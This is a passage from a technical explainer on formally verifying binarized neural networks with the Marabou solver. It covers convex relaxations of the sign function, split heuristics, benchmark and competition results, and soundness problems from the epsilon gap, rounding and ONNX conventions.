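The merged layer computes the same function, so merging loses no precision. It makes every linear program in the search smaller but doesn't reduce the number of phases. The handwritten-digit network from the previous section has six blocks with 220 neurons in total, so it has 440 variables for weighted and normalized sums before the output layer. Because the first block has no sign layer, its two linear layers can merge with the two in the next block. Full merging leaves 170 variables, one for each sign neuron's pre-activation.

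### The trapezoid

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Since x lies between −1 and 1, b₁ lies between −2 and 4, and b₂ lies between −2 and 6. Either neuron could be in either phase, so the best lower bound this method gives for y is −2. That bound is too low, because reaching it would require x to be both below −1/3 and above 1/2.

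A solver can keep track of the shared x by putting both neurons into one linear program. But a linear program can only describe convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The graph of the sign function isn't convex, so Amir and colleagues replace it with the smallest convex region that contains it.

Suppose b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of f = sign(b) then has two flat pieces, one at height −1 from b = l to just short of 0, and one at height 1 from b = 0 to u. Their ends are the points (l, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (u, 1). (The second point isn't on the graph, since sign(0) is 1, but the graph comes arbitrarily close to it.) Joining the four points gives a trapezoid, and each edge gives an inequality:

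- f ≥ −1, the bottom edge
- f ≤ 1, the top edge
- f ≤ −(2/l)·b + 1, the edge from (l, −1) to (0, 1), which rises by 2 over a distance of −l
- f ≥ (2/u)·b − 1, the edge from (0, −1) to (u, 1), which rises by 2 over a distance of u

In the example, the last inequality becomes f₁ ≥ b₁/2 − 1 for the first neuron and f₂ ≥ b₂/3 − 1 for the second. Minimising f₁ + f₂ under all these constraints gives

x = −1/3, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 10/3, f₁ = −1, f₂ = 1/9, y = −8/9

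The lower bound on y has risen from −2 to −8/9. If the query were y ≤ −0.9, the solver could now return UNSAT without a split. The actual query, y ≤ −0.5, is still undecided.

Computing these bounds is slow because the solver has to solve two linear programs for each variable, one to minimise it and one to maximise it. For the handwritten-digit network, that means up to 340 linear programs for the pre-activations alone. Amir and colleagues therefore run this step only once per query, before the search starts.

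### Symbolic bounds

During the search, they use a cheaper method called symbolic bound tightening. For each neuron v, the solver keeps two linear expressions in the network's inputs, a symbolic lower bound sl(v) and a symbolic upper bound su(v). To pass through a weighted sum layer, it multiplies these expressions by the weights and adds them up. For a sign neuron, Amir and colleagues use

sl(f) = (2/u)·sl(b) − 1

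su(f) = −(2/l)·su(b) + 1

These are the slanted edges of the trapezoid, with b replaced by its own symbolic bound. The method omits the flat edges because it allows each neuron only one expression as a lower bound and one as an upper bound.

In the example, b₁ and b₂ are already linear in x, so each is its own symbolic bound. The lower bounds on the two outputs are

sl(f₁) = ½(3x + 1) − 1 = 3x/2 − 1/2

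sl(f₂) = ⅓(−4x + 2) − 1 = −4x/3 − 1/3

Their sum is x/6 − 5/6, which is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −1. This bound is slightly weaker than the −8/9 from the linear program, but computing it takes only a few multiplications and additions. It is tighter than the bound from interval arithmetic because both expressions contain the same x, and 3x/2 and −4x/3 nearly cancel.

Dropping the flat edges can loosen the bounds. The symbolic upper bounds, 3x + 2 and −4x + 3, add up to 5 − x, which allows y to reach 6, although two signs can never add up to more than 2. A solver therefore has to keep the old bound whenever the symbolic one is looser.

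Since y can only be −2, 0 or 2, any lower bound above −2 proves that y is at least 0. None of the bounds above uses this fact. Amir and colleagues treat y as a real number and describe no rounding step. Integer programming, which extends linear programs with variables restricted to whole numbers, can exploit the gaps between possible values. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, do so for every neuron after the first layer by placing its threshold midway between two neighbouring values that its weighted sum can take.

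### Why a jump is hard to relax

At x = −1/3, the linear program's solution gives an output of −8/9, but the real network outputs 2. The relaxation allows f₁ to be −1 at b₁ = 0, where the real neuron outputs +1. It also allows f₂ to be 1/9 at b₂ = 10/3, where the real neuron again outputs +1. The slanted edge starts at (0, −1) and reaches height 1 only at b₂ = 6, so it permits outputs below 1 everywhere between 0 and 6.

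Tightening the bounds helps less for a sign neuron than for a ReLU. The best convex relaxation of a ReLU is a triangle whose height at b = 0 is −lu/(u − l). This height is 4/3 for bounds of −2 and 4, but only 0.005 for bounds of −0.01 and 0.01, so the relaxation becomes nearly exact as the bounds tighten. The sign neuron's trapezoid has a height of 2 at b = 0 in both cases. Tighter bounds make it narrower, but the uncertainty about the output remains until they exclude one of the phases. These uncertainties add up in the next layer. If 50 undecided neurons feed into a weighted sum there, interval arithmetic can only confine the sum to a range 100 wide.

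The trapezoid is already the smallest convex shape around each neuron, so drawing a different one wouldn't help. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give the same four-sided relaxation for a step function in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They prove that a large family of verifiers can never do better than the best relaxation of each layer taken separately. For the example network, with the bounds above, such methods can't improve on −8/9.

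The practical effect of this limit is clearer for ReLU networks, on which Salman and colleagues ran experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The smallest perturbation that an attack could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest ℓ∞ radius that the relaxations could prove safe, and the best layer-by-layer relaxation barely narrowed the gap. They ran no such experiment on sign networks.

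Integer programs for BNNs have the same looseness. They represent a neuron's phase by a variable z that is 0 or 1, and link it to the pre-activation b by constraints such as l(1 − z) ≤ b ≤ uz. To get bounds quickly, an integer-programming solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1. Setting f = 2z − 1 then turns these two constraints into the slanted edges of the trapezoid. Kim and Luedtke attribute the slowness of solving the natural formulation to constraints of this type, known as big-M constraints.

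One way past the limit is to reason about several neurons together. In the example, the pair (f₁, f₂) can be (−1, 1), (1, 1) or (1, −1), but never (−1, −1). All three possible pairs satisfy f₁ + f₂ ≥ 0, so adding this inequality would answer the query without a split. Such inequalities are hard to find in a large network. Kim and Luedtke work forwards through the network, solving small single-layer integer programs to check which candidate inequalities hold. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues instead tighten the bounds with semidefinite programs.

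### Where to split

When the solver can't decide the query from the bounds, it has to split into cases. In the example, one split on b₁ is enough. In the positive branch, f₁ is 1, so y is at least 0 whatever f₂ is. In the negative branch, 3x + 1 is below 0, so x is below −1/3. That puts b₂ above 10/3, so f₂ must be 1 and y is 0. Since y can't be −0.5 or less in either branch, the solver returns UNSAT after two cases instead of four.

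The negative branch depends on recomputing the bounds after the split. With the old range of −2 to 6 for b₂, the linear program in that branch would still give a lower bound of about −8/9. The new range, from 10/3 to 6, fixes the second neuron's phase because it contains only positive values. A method fast enough to repeat throughout the search is therefore useful even when its individual bounds are weaker.

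The choice of neuron matters much more in a large network. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes Marabou's parallel mode, called split-and-conquer. It divides a query into parts and gives each part a time limit. If a part runs out of time, the solver divides it again and gives the new parts more time. One strategy halves the range of an input, which works well for networks with few inputs. But an image has hundreds of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel rarely settles any neuron's phase. The alternative is to split on the neurons.

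Good splits produce parts that are easy and similar in difficulty. As an example, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues compare a split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose parts take 150 and 160. Both take 310 seconds in total, but with two processors the first takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

The solver can't know these times in advance, so it uses a rough substitute called polarity. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues introduced it for ReLUs, and Amir and colleagues use the same formula for a sign neuron with l < 0 < u:

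p = (u + l)/(u − l)

Polarity lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when the interval extends equally far on both sides of zero. The share of the interval below zero is (1 − p)/2. In the example, b₁ has polarity (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 1/3, so a third of its interval is negative. For b₂, the polarity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 1/2, and only a quarter is negative. The heuristic picks b₁, whose polarity is closer to 0. (A split on b₂ would also have answered this query, so the example shows how the rule works but not that it helps.)

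The argument for polarity differs somewhat between ReLU and sign neurons. A ReLU's inactive phase fixes its output at 0, while its active phase allows a range of outputs, so splitting on a neuron with polarity near 1 tends to produce one easy subproblem and one hard one. A sign neuron's output is constant in both phases, so any imbalance must come from the pre-activation, b. For example, if b lies between −10 and 1, the positive branch confines it to between 0 and 1. This strongly restricts the earlier layers and may make the positive branch much easier than the negative one.

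Amir and colleagues also prefer neurons in early layers, because fixing one there can tighten the bounds of everything after it. Their solver considers the first five undecided sign neurons, in the order the network computes them, and splits on the one with the smallest polarity. "Smallest" must mean closest to zero, as Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues put it, since a polarity of −0.9 would be a poor choice. Amir and colleagues chose five by trial and error. The ReLU version also used a setting of 5, but there it meant the first 5% of undecided neurons. In their experiments, splitting by polarity helped more than any of the other three devices.

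Later versions of Marabou keep the general approach but change its components. According to Wu, Isac and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 analyses the whole network again each time the search reaches a new state. By default, it does this with a method called DeepPoly or CROWN, which also bounds each neuron by linear expressions. Tightening bounds with linear programs is now optional and requires an external solver. The main search now splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total violation that DeepSoI tries to reduce, instead of choosing splits by polarity. In split-and-conquer mode, Marabou by default divides input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits on neurons otherwise.

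## How much can the method verify in practice?

Amir and colleagues tested their extension of Marabou, which adds rules for the sign function, on two small networks. It solved most robustness queries in under two hours each, and many of the results were proofs. On larger binarized networks that are accurate enough to be useful, Marabou with these rules has found counterexamples but no proofs. Those results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers from different research groups on the same queries.

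### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Amir and colleagues used it to train the network with 170 sign neurons described earlier, which has about 47,000 weights and labels 90% of images correctly. They wrote one query for each of 500 correctly labelled test images, with fifty queries at each of ten ℓ∞ radii: 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Marabou had eight processor cores and 5,000 seconds per query.

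Marabou solved 458 of the 500 queries with layer merging, both kinds of bound tightening and polarity-based splitting switched on. Amir and colleagues then switched off one technique at a time. Marabou was noticeably slower without layer merging and solved 436 queries, and it solved only 218 without polarity-based splitting.

The drop to 218 overstates what polarity itself contributes. When Amir and colleagues switched it off, Marabou went back to its default strategy of halving the range of an input, which is a poor way to split a query with 784 pixels. The experiment therefore shows that splitting on neurons is much better than splitting on pixels, but not that choosing the neuron by polarity is better than using another rule, such as always taking the first undecided one.

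The two bound-tightening techniques, the linear-programming relaxation and symbolic bounds, each slowed Marabou slightly on balance. They helped somewhat on UNSAT queries, where the full configuration solved one more query than either reduced version. It beat the version without linear programming on 13% of instances and the version without symbolic bounds on 21%.

Amir and colleagues leave the reasons open. One plausible reason is that good bounds are needed for a proof but not for a counterexample, so much of the time spent on bounds is wasted when a query is satisfiable. The shape of the trapezoid may matter too, since tighter bounds on a sign neuron help little until they exclude one of its phases.

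### A problem with the radii

Amir and colleagues write that pixel values run from 0 to 1, yet half of their radii are 1 or more. If the radii use the same scale, a box of radius 1 around any image contains every possible image, because no pixel can change by more than 1. The network would then be robust only if it gave every image the same label. A network with 90% accuracy on ten digits does not, and any correctly labelled image of a different digit is a counterexample. The answer to 250 of the 500 queries would therefore be SAT, and no solver would be needed to find it.

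The radii may instead be on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. A radius of 15 would then be about 6% of the brightness range, a sensible size for a robustness test. But the five smallest radii, from 0.1 to 0.5, would be less than one brightness step. A box that small contains no image file except the original, so the only other inputs a proof would cover have fractional pixel values, which these files can't store.

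Either way, half the queries provide little information about robustness, although they still test the solver's speed. Even if Marabou solved all 250 of these, it must also have solved at least 208 of the 250 informative queries. Amir and colleagues published their queries, so anyone can settle the question of scale by checking the bounds in them.

### Clothing, with max-pooling

Amir and colleagues used the second network to test whether the method can handle partially binarized networks. It follows the XNOR-Net design and classifies images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten categories. It has two binary convolution blocks, one with three filters (grids of weights) and one with two, followed by batch normalization and an ordinary output layer. Its accuracy is 70.97%, which Amir and colleagues call modest.

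They wrote 300 queries from correctly labelled test images, fifty at each of six radii, and allowed two hours per query. Because of the results on the digit network, they kept layer merging and polarity-based splitting but switched off both kinds of bound tightening. Marabou solved 203 of the queries, and the times in the table are averages over those.

| ℓ∞ radius | Proofs (UNSAT) | Time per proof | Counterexamples (SAT) | Time per counterexample | No answer |
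|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 5 s | 15 | 909 s | 12 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 12 s | 15 | 1,628 s | 15 |
| 0.15 | 29 | 5 s | 9 | 1,113 s | 12 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 5 s | 10 | 1,388 s | 16 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 5 s | 9 | 1,426 s | 19 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 27 s | 7 | 1,551 s | 23 |
| All | 138 | 9 s | 65 | 1,318 s | 97 |

Counterexamples took over 140 times as long as proofs on average, even though a solver can stop at the first counterexample but must rule out every branch of the search to complete a proof. The 138 proofs took about 21 minutes in total, while the 97 unanswered queries took roughly nine-tenths of all running time.

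Amir and colleagues conclude that the search for counterexamples needs more work. The sign rules may be part of the reason. If simple bounds already fix nearly every neuron's phase, a proof needs very few splits. When many phases remain open, the solver has to search, and its repairs can't carry a requirement on the output back through a sign neuron to the input. If this explanation is right, Marabou is slow whenever it has a lot to search, whether or not a counterexample exists, and the 97 unanswered queries could include robust images as well as vulnerable ones.

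If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 lets a pixel in the middle of the range move across 60% of it. Marabou proved 20 of the 50 images robust at that radius, compared with 23 at a radius one-sixth as large. On that scale, this would be surprising for a network with no special training for robustness, and Amir and colleagues mention none. If the radii were instead fractions of a single brightness step, both the quick proofs and the flat trend would be easy to explain. This evidence is only circumstantial, but it is a reason to check the scale before citing the 138 proofs to show robustness to visible changes.

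Amir and colleagues left a comparison with SAT-based verifiers to future work, so their experiments don't show whether Marabou is faster or slower than those tools on strictly binarized networks.

### An outside test on traffic signs

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, tool authors fix their settings before the final queries are public, and the organisers run each tool on rented machines of equal cost. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and an incorrect result incurs a 150-point penalty.

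Postovan and Erașcu contributed a benchmark of three binarized networks that sort German traffic signs into 43 classes.

| Input image | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

These networks have 19 to 37 times as many parameters as the digit network has weights. Their images are in colour, with three values per pixel, and the largest network has 12,288 inputs, compared with 784 for the digit network. All three networks use binarized convolutions, and the two more accurate ones also contain max-pooling and batch normalization. According to Postovan and Erașcu, no tool from the 2022 competition could handle the benchmark.

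For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three test images at random and wrote a query for each of five ℓ∞ radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), making 45 queries in total. The competition allows six hours per benchmark, which left 480 seconds for each query. The radii have the same values as the five largest in the MNIST experiment, but here the scale is clear. In their printed example, a pixel with value 24 may range from 14 to 34 at radius 10, so the radii are measured in brightness steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

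### Counterexamples but no proofs in 2023

Four of the seven tools in the 2023 competition returned answers on this benchmark, but none of the four proved any of the queries. They were Marabou; α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases; PyRAT, which computes an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs; and NeuralSAT, which adapts the way SAT solvers learn from failed branches.

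Postovan and Erașcu published provisional counts of counterexamples soon after the competition, and Brix and colleagues later published the final counts.

| Tool | Provisional: counterexamples | Provisional: penalties | Final: counterexamples | Final: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |

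In the provisional results, Marabou was the only tool with a positive score. It gained 180 points for 18 counterexamples and lost 150 for one penalty, which left it with 30. α,β-CROWN found more than twice as many counterexamples but scored −60 because of its three penalties. In the final results, α,β-CROWN led with 420 points, followed by Marabou with 190 and PyRAT with 80, while NeuralSAT scored −5,250.

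For the first three tools, the final count equals the provisional counterexamples plus the penalties. This fits the organisers' decision to recompute the network outputs from the inputs and ignore the outputs that tools had written in their counterexample files. But NeuralSAT's answers all became penalties. The final report attributes NeuralSAT's penalties to badly parsed constraints in a different benchmark, which doesn't match the report's table for the traffic signs.

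The provisional figures, which put Marabou first, are out of date. In the final figures, Marabou found fewer than half as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN.

Marabou probably found 12 of its 19 counterexamples by running the network on trial inputs. Brix and colleagues list times for these of about a hundredth of a second or less beyond the tool's start-up time, and a Simplex search could hardly finish that fast on a network with about a million parameters. The other seven took between 1 and 276 seconds.

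The times also suggest that counterexamples were easier to find at larger radii, although this depends on the order of the queries. The report seems to list them in groups of five, one group per image, by increasing radius. In one group, Marabou had no answer for the first query, then took 47 seconds, 7 seconds and almost no time for the next three. The three queries that α,β-CROWN failed to answer also appear to be among those with the smallest radii in their groups.

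Some of the queries may have been trivial. In two groups, Marabou was almost instant at every radius it solved, and all eight of PyRAT's counterexamples come from those groups. Postovan and Erașcu do not mention checking whether the networks labelled the chosen images correctly. If a query uses the true label and the network misclassifies the image, the unchanged image is a counterexample at every radius. Given the accuracy figures, though, this would probably affect only about four of the 45 queries.

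### Can Marabou handle binarized convolutions?

Postovan and Erașcu write that they could not use the sign extension because it cannot handle their binarized convolution layers, but the same paper reports Marabou's results on networks made of such layers. This looks contradictory, and no source explains it.

The method can handle binarized convolutions in principle. Amir and colleagues treat a convolution as a weighted sum, and their Fashion-MNIST network contains two. The obstacle was therefore more likely in the software, perhaps in how Marabou read the layers from a file. Amir and colleagues loaded their networks in TensorFlow's format, whereas the competition uses ONNX, a format shared across machine-learning libraries. Marabou's developers had also kept changing the tool since the original experiments.

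The competition results don't show that the sign rules can handle these layers, either. Marabou found 19 counterexamples, which shows that it could load and run the traffic-sign networks, but it returned no proofs. A tool can find a counterexample just by running the network on the right input, whereas proving that none exists requires representing every layer as constraints and reasoning about all inputs in the box. Marabou's ability to do this for networks of this kind and size remained untested.

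### Why nobody proved anything

Results from the following year's competition largely explain the lack of proofs. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report that α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for all 45 traffic-sign queries, while PyRAT found four. NeuralSAT received 11 penalties because its output didn't follow the expected format.

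After the organisers corrected for the format, NeuralSAT's total for that part of the competition rose from 46.4 to 70.9. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so 11 correct answers out of 45 would add 24.4 points, almost exactly the increase. All 11 of NeuralSAT's rejected counterexamples were therefore probably valid.

Every query in 2024 had a counterexample, so even a perfect verifier would have proved none. In 2023, α,β-CROWN refuted 42 of the 45 queries, so at most three were provable. The zeros in the proof column are therefore mainly due to the networks, and they don't show that the verifiers are too weak.

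The 45 queries include nine at radius 1, one for each pairing of a network with an image, and all nine had counterexamples in 2024. Changing each colour value by at most 1 out of 255 was enough to change the network's answer, or at least to make another label tie with the correct one, even in networks with over 95% accuracy. However, the queries allow fractional pixel values, so a counterexample need not correspond to an image that a file could store.

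A benchmark can measure how well tools prove robustness only if it contains some robust cases. Brix and colleagues report that, for a benchmark of vision transformers, a different type of image classifier, the α,β-CROWN team first removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a basic method could easily verify. α,β-CROWN then proved 84 of the 200 remaining queries in 2024. The traffic-sign benchmark could similarly use images that survive an attack, radii below one brightness step, or networks trained to be more robust.

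Brix and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition, Marabou proved 135 of the 186 queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and refuted another 46. But those are small ReLU networks with five inputs each, so the result is weak evidence of how well Marabou can verify sign networks that take whole images.

Marabou took part in VNN-COMP 2024 but did not enter the traffic-sign benchmark again. The organisers had moved that benchmark to a secondary track because fewer than half of the teams voted for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven participating tools, and Marabou is not among them. The evidence that the sign rules can prove robustness therefore still comes from the small networks that Amir and colleagues trained.

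## Can the solver's answers be trusted when activations jump?

An UNSAT verdict is reliable only if the solver has accounted for every input that P allows. The sign rules of Amir and colleagues can miss some inputs, because the two branches of SignSplit require the pre-activation b to be either at most −ε or at least 0. Once the solver has split on a neuron, it excludes every input that puts b between −ε and 0, where the real neuron outputs −1. If all the counterexamples to a query are among those inputs, the solver can wrongly return UNSAT.

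### The gap below zero

This can happen even in the toy network, where b = (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the output y is twice the sign of b. Let P require x₁ to be between 1 and 2 and x₂ to be between −1 and 2.001, and let Q require y ≤ 0. The input (1, 2.001) gives b = −0.0005 and y = −2, so the correct verdict is SAT. If ε is 0.001, no allowed input brings b down to −0.001, so the negative branch fails. The positive branch also fails because y = 2 violates Q, and the solver returns UNSAT.

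The gap appears only when the solver splits. SignCorrect and Success compare b with exactly 0, so a search that tried (1, 2.001) before splitting would accept it. The solver's answer to this query therefore depends on the search order.

Amir and colleagues claim correctness only for a sufficiently small ε, and they give no value. A small enough ε always exists. In any counterexample, each neuron in its negative phase has a pre-activation some distance below zero, and an ε no larger than the smallest of these distances keeps the counterexample in one of the branches. However, these distances can't be calculated without already having the counterexample.

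A wrong proof might still be correct for a slightly smaller set of inputs, but this isn't guaranteed. In the toy query, lowering the limit on x₂ from 2.001 to 2 makes the UNSAT verdict true. But if two neurons have pre-activations b₁ = 0.5 − x and b₂ = x − 0.5001, both are negative only when x is between 0.5 and 0.5001. With ε = 0.001, the solver misses this interval even if it lies in the middle of the box, where shrinking the box slightly would not remove it.

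### When a safe ε can be computed

Inside a binary block, the weighted sum can take only finitely many values, which makes it possible to calculate a safe ε. Consider a neuron with 50 inputs, where all inputs and weights are −1 or +1. If k of the 50 products are +1, their sum is k − (50 − k) = 2k − 50, which is always even. With a bias of −0.3, the pre-activations closest to zero are

…, −4.3, −2.3, −0.3, 1.7, 3.7, …

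No possible value lies strictly between −0.3 and 0, so any ε up to 0.3 is safe for this neuron.

Batch normalization rescales these values, which changes the limit on ε. If it multiplies them by 0.01, the negative value closest to zero is −0.003. If it multiplies them by −0.01, the signs flip and the closest negative value is −0.017, which comes from 1.7. If a solver uses one ε for the whole network, that ε has to be within the smallest limit of any neuron.

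Moving the threshold can raise that limit. Kim and Luedtke's midpoint rule, described earlier, would change the bias from −0.3 to −1, so the sums on either side of the threshold, 0 and 2, would give −1 and 1. The neuron would behave as before on every input it can receive, and any ε up to 1 would be safe.

One cannot compute a safe ε for a neuron whose pre-activation varies continuously with the pixels, because that value can be negative and arbitrarily close to zero. In the digit network that Amir and colleagues verified, the first block has no sign layer, so the first 50 sign neurons are of this kind. The other 120 receive only −1s and +1s, so one could compute a safe ε for them.

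The first layer may still have a margin if only real image files matter. When pixels are multiples of 1/255 and the weights are −1 or +1, every weighted sum is also a multiple of 1/255. The pre-activation then has a largest negative value, −m, and no image file falls into the gap between −ε and 0 if ε is no larger than m. An UNSAT verdict on the continuous box could still be wrong for pixel values between these multiples, but the gap could not make the solver miss a counterexample that is an actual image file.

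### Allowing both phases at zero

The gap disappears if both phases include zero. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, encode a sign neuron this way. Given bounds l and u on b, they add a variable β that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

l·β ≤ b ≤ u·(1 − β) and f = 1 − 2β

If β is 0, b lies between 0 and u and the output f is 1. If β is 1, b lies between l and 0 and f is −1. The two cases cover every possible b, but at b = 0 both apply, so f can be either 1 or −1. Setting ε to 0 in SignSplit would have the same effect.

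This closed encoding contains every true behaviour of the network plus a few false ones, so an UNSAT verdict is still safe, but a SAT verdict may be false. For example, if x₂ in the toy network can go up to and including 2, the smallest possible b is 0, and the real network always outputs 2. But the closed encoding also allows f = −1 and an output of −2 for the input (1, 2).

| Treatment of zero | b just below 0 | b exactly 0 | Verdict that may be wrong |
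|---|---|---|---|
| SignSplit with ε above 0 | ignored after a split | output +1 | UNSAT |
| Both phases include 0 | output −1 | output −1 or +1 | SAT |

The closed encoding is safer because running the network on one input is enough to check a SAT verdict, while UNSAT has no equally simple test. However, when the check fails, the solver must keep searching or report that the result is unknown, so it is no longer strictly complete. Lazarus and Kochenderfer treat every solution they find as a counterexample, which is justified unless some pre-activation is exactly zero.

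Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues describe the sign function by two polynomial conditions on its input b and output f, f² = 1 and f·b ≥ 0, which allow f to be either 1 or −1 when b is zero. They use these conditions to prove robustness, so the extra output at zero can make a proof fail but can't make a false one succeed.

### Rounding errors

So far, b has been an exact real number, but most solvers and networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 gives about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A sign neuron with this pre-activation returns −1 when it should return +1, and it passes this error of 2 on to the next layer. A ReLU's output would be off by no more than the rounding error.

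Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose computed pre-activation is −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴. Near 100, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so rounding in a sum of that size could easily produce this value, and the true sign could be positive or negative. An integer-programming solver that assigns the wrong sign may accept an impossible solution or miss a real one. The researchers therefore added a margin of 10⁻⁷ for deciding signs in their comparison with integer programming.

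If the encoding lets the solver choose either sign whenever b is within a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero, errors in b smaller than the margin can't cause a false proof. If the encoding instead excludes values of b within the margin, it has the same kind of gap as SignSplit.

For their own method, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the exact one. This makes the resulting lower bound valid despite rounding in the solver. But the bound applies to the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. The network on a device also rounds, and a different processor or order of addition may round differently.

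Lazarus and Kochenderfer cite Jia and Rinard's 2020 finding that rounding errors can make a network unsafe even after it has passed verification. The danger is greatest where continuous inputs enter the network. Inside a binary block, the sums are small whole numbers, which floating-point arithmetic represents exactly, and a margin of 0.3 is far larger than any likely rounding error in the bias.

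### What software returns at zero

The sign function's value at zero also varies between programs. Larq, the library that Amir and colleagues used to train the digit network, returns +1, as their definition does. The Sign operator in ONNX, the file format used in the verification competition, returns 0. On the input (1, 2), the toy network would output 2 under the first convention and 0 under the second. A solver that allows only −1 and +1 would verify a slightly different network from the one in the ONNX file.

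A network can avoid the third value, 0, by applying ONNX's Sign, adding 0.1 and applying Sign again. This gives −1 for negative numbers and +1 for everything else, including zero. Anyone verifying a converted network should check that the conversion includes a step like this.

How much this matters depends on the thresholds. If a neuron with 50 binary inputs has a threshold of exactly 0, a tie occurs whenever 25 products are +1 and 25 are −1, which happens for about 11% of input combinations. An exact tie inside a binary block is unlikely with the fractional thresholds that batch normalization usually produces.

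### Checking counterexamples

A SAT verdict is easy to test in principle, but rounding complicates the test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's constraints by a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the set of allowed inputs. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the input box, and both answers could count as correct.

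In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy P exactly. They ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and compared the output with Q. If the output satisfied Q exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another tool's proof. If it satisfied Q only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they didn't penalise the tool that reported it, but they didn't use it to refute another tool's proof.

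The output tolerance suits networks in which small rounding errors stay small. But in the networks of the traffic-sign benchmark, which is still part of the competition, one wrong sign activation in a hidden layer can shift the scores by far more than 10⁻⁴. A tool could therefore report an input that is a counterexample in exact arithmetic but fails the check. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output settles borderline cases for the competition but not for every possible implementation.

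Some tools also account for rounding when they prove properties. For example, PyRAT's developers state in the competition report that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Checking proofs

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to write out proofs of UNSAT verdicts that a separate, simpler program can check. A proof is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each branching point records a case split, and each leaf shows why the constraints in that branch contradict one another.

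One split was enough to settle the toy query with x₂ between −1 and 1 and y ≤ 0, so such a tree would have two leaves. The positive leaf would show that y = 2, which contradicts y ≤ 0, and the negative leaf would show that b is at least 0.5 and so cannot be below zero.

In a larger network, deriving a contradiction may require adding multiples of many equations. The leaf then lists the multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. The solver finds them, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare the result with the bounds. If the solver used an activation function to tighten a bound, the tree must also include a justification for that step.

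Isac and colleagues tested proof production on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query.

Those networks contain only ReLUs. Isac and colleagues write that the approach could also be applied to the sign function, but they describe it only for ReLUs. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues write that proof production works with only "a subset of the features supported by Marabou". Neither statement establishes that Marabou can certify a result about a BNN. Wu and colleagues also write that proof production did not yet support parallel solving in 2024. Polarity-based splitting is part of the parallel mode, so Marabou could not produce proofs for runs like those of Amir and colleagues.

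Proofs for sign neurons would also need a different split. A checker must confirm that the branches cover every case. The ReLU branches b ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0 do, but SignSplit's branches, b ≤ −ε and b ≥ 0, miss the values between −ε and 0. If a checker accepted SignSplit anyway, it would approve the false UNSAT verdict from the start of this section, because both leaves contain a valid contradiction. Using b ≤ 0 for the negative branch would fix this, but like any closed encoding, it could produce false counterexamples at zero.

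A checker may also have bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed another checker for Marabou's proofs in the theorem prover Imandra to provide stronger guarantees than the built-in one.

### A certified solver for Boolean networks

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver and a proof checker specifically for BNNs. Because their networks have single-bit inputs and whole-number biases, the solver and checker need neither ε nor floating-point arithmetic. Each neuron outputs "true" exactly when at least k of its n conditions hold, where a condition is an input bit or its negation.

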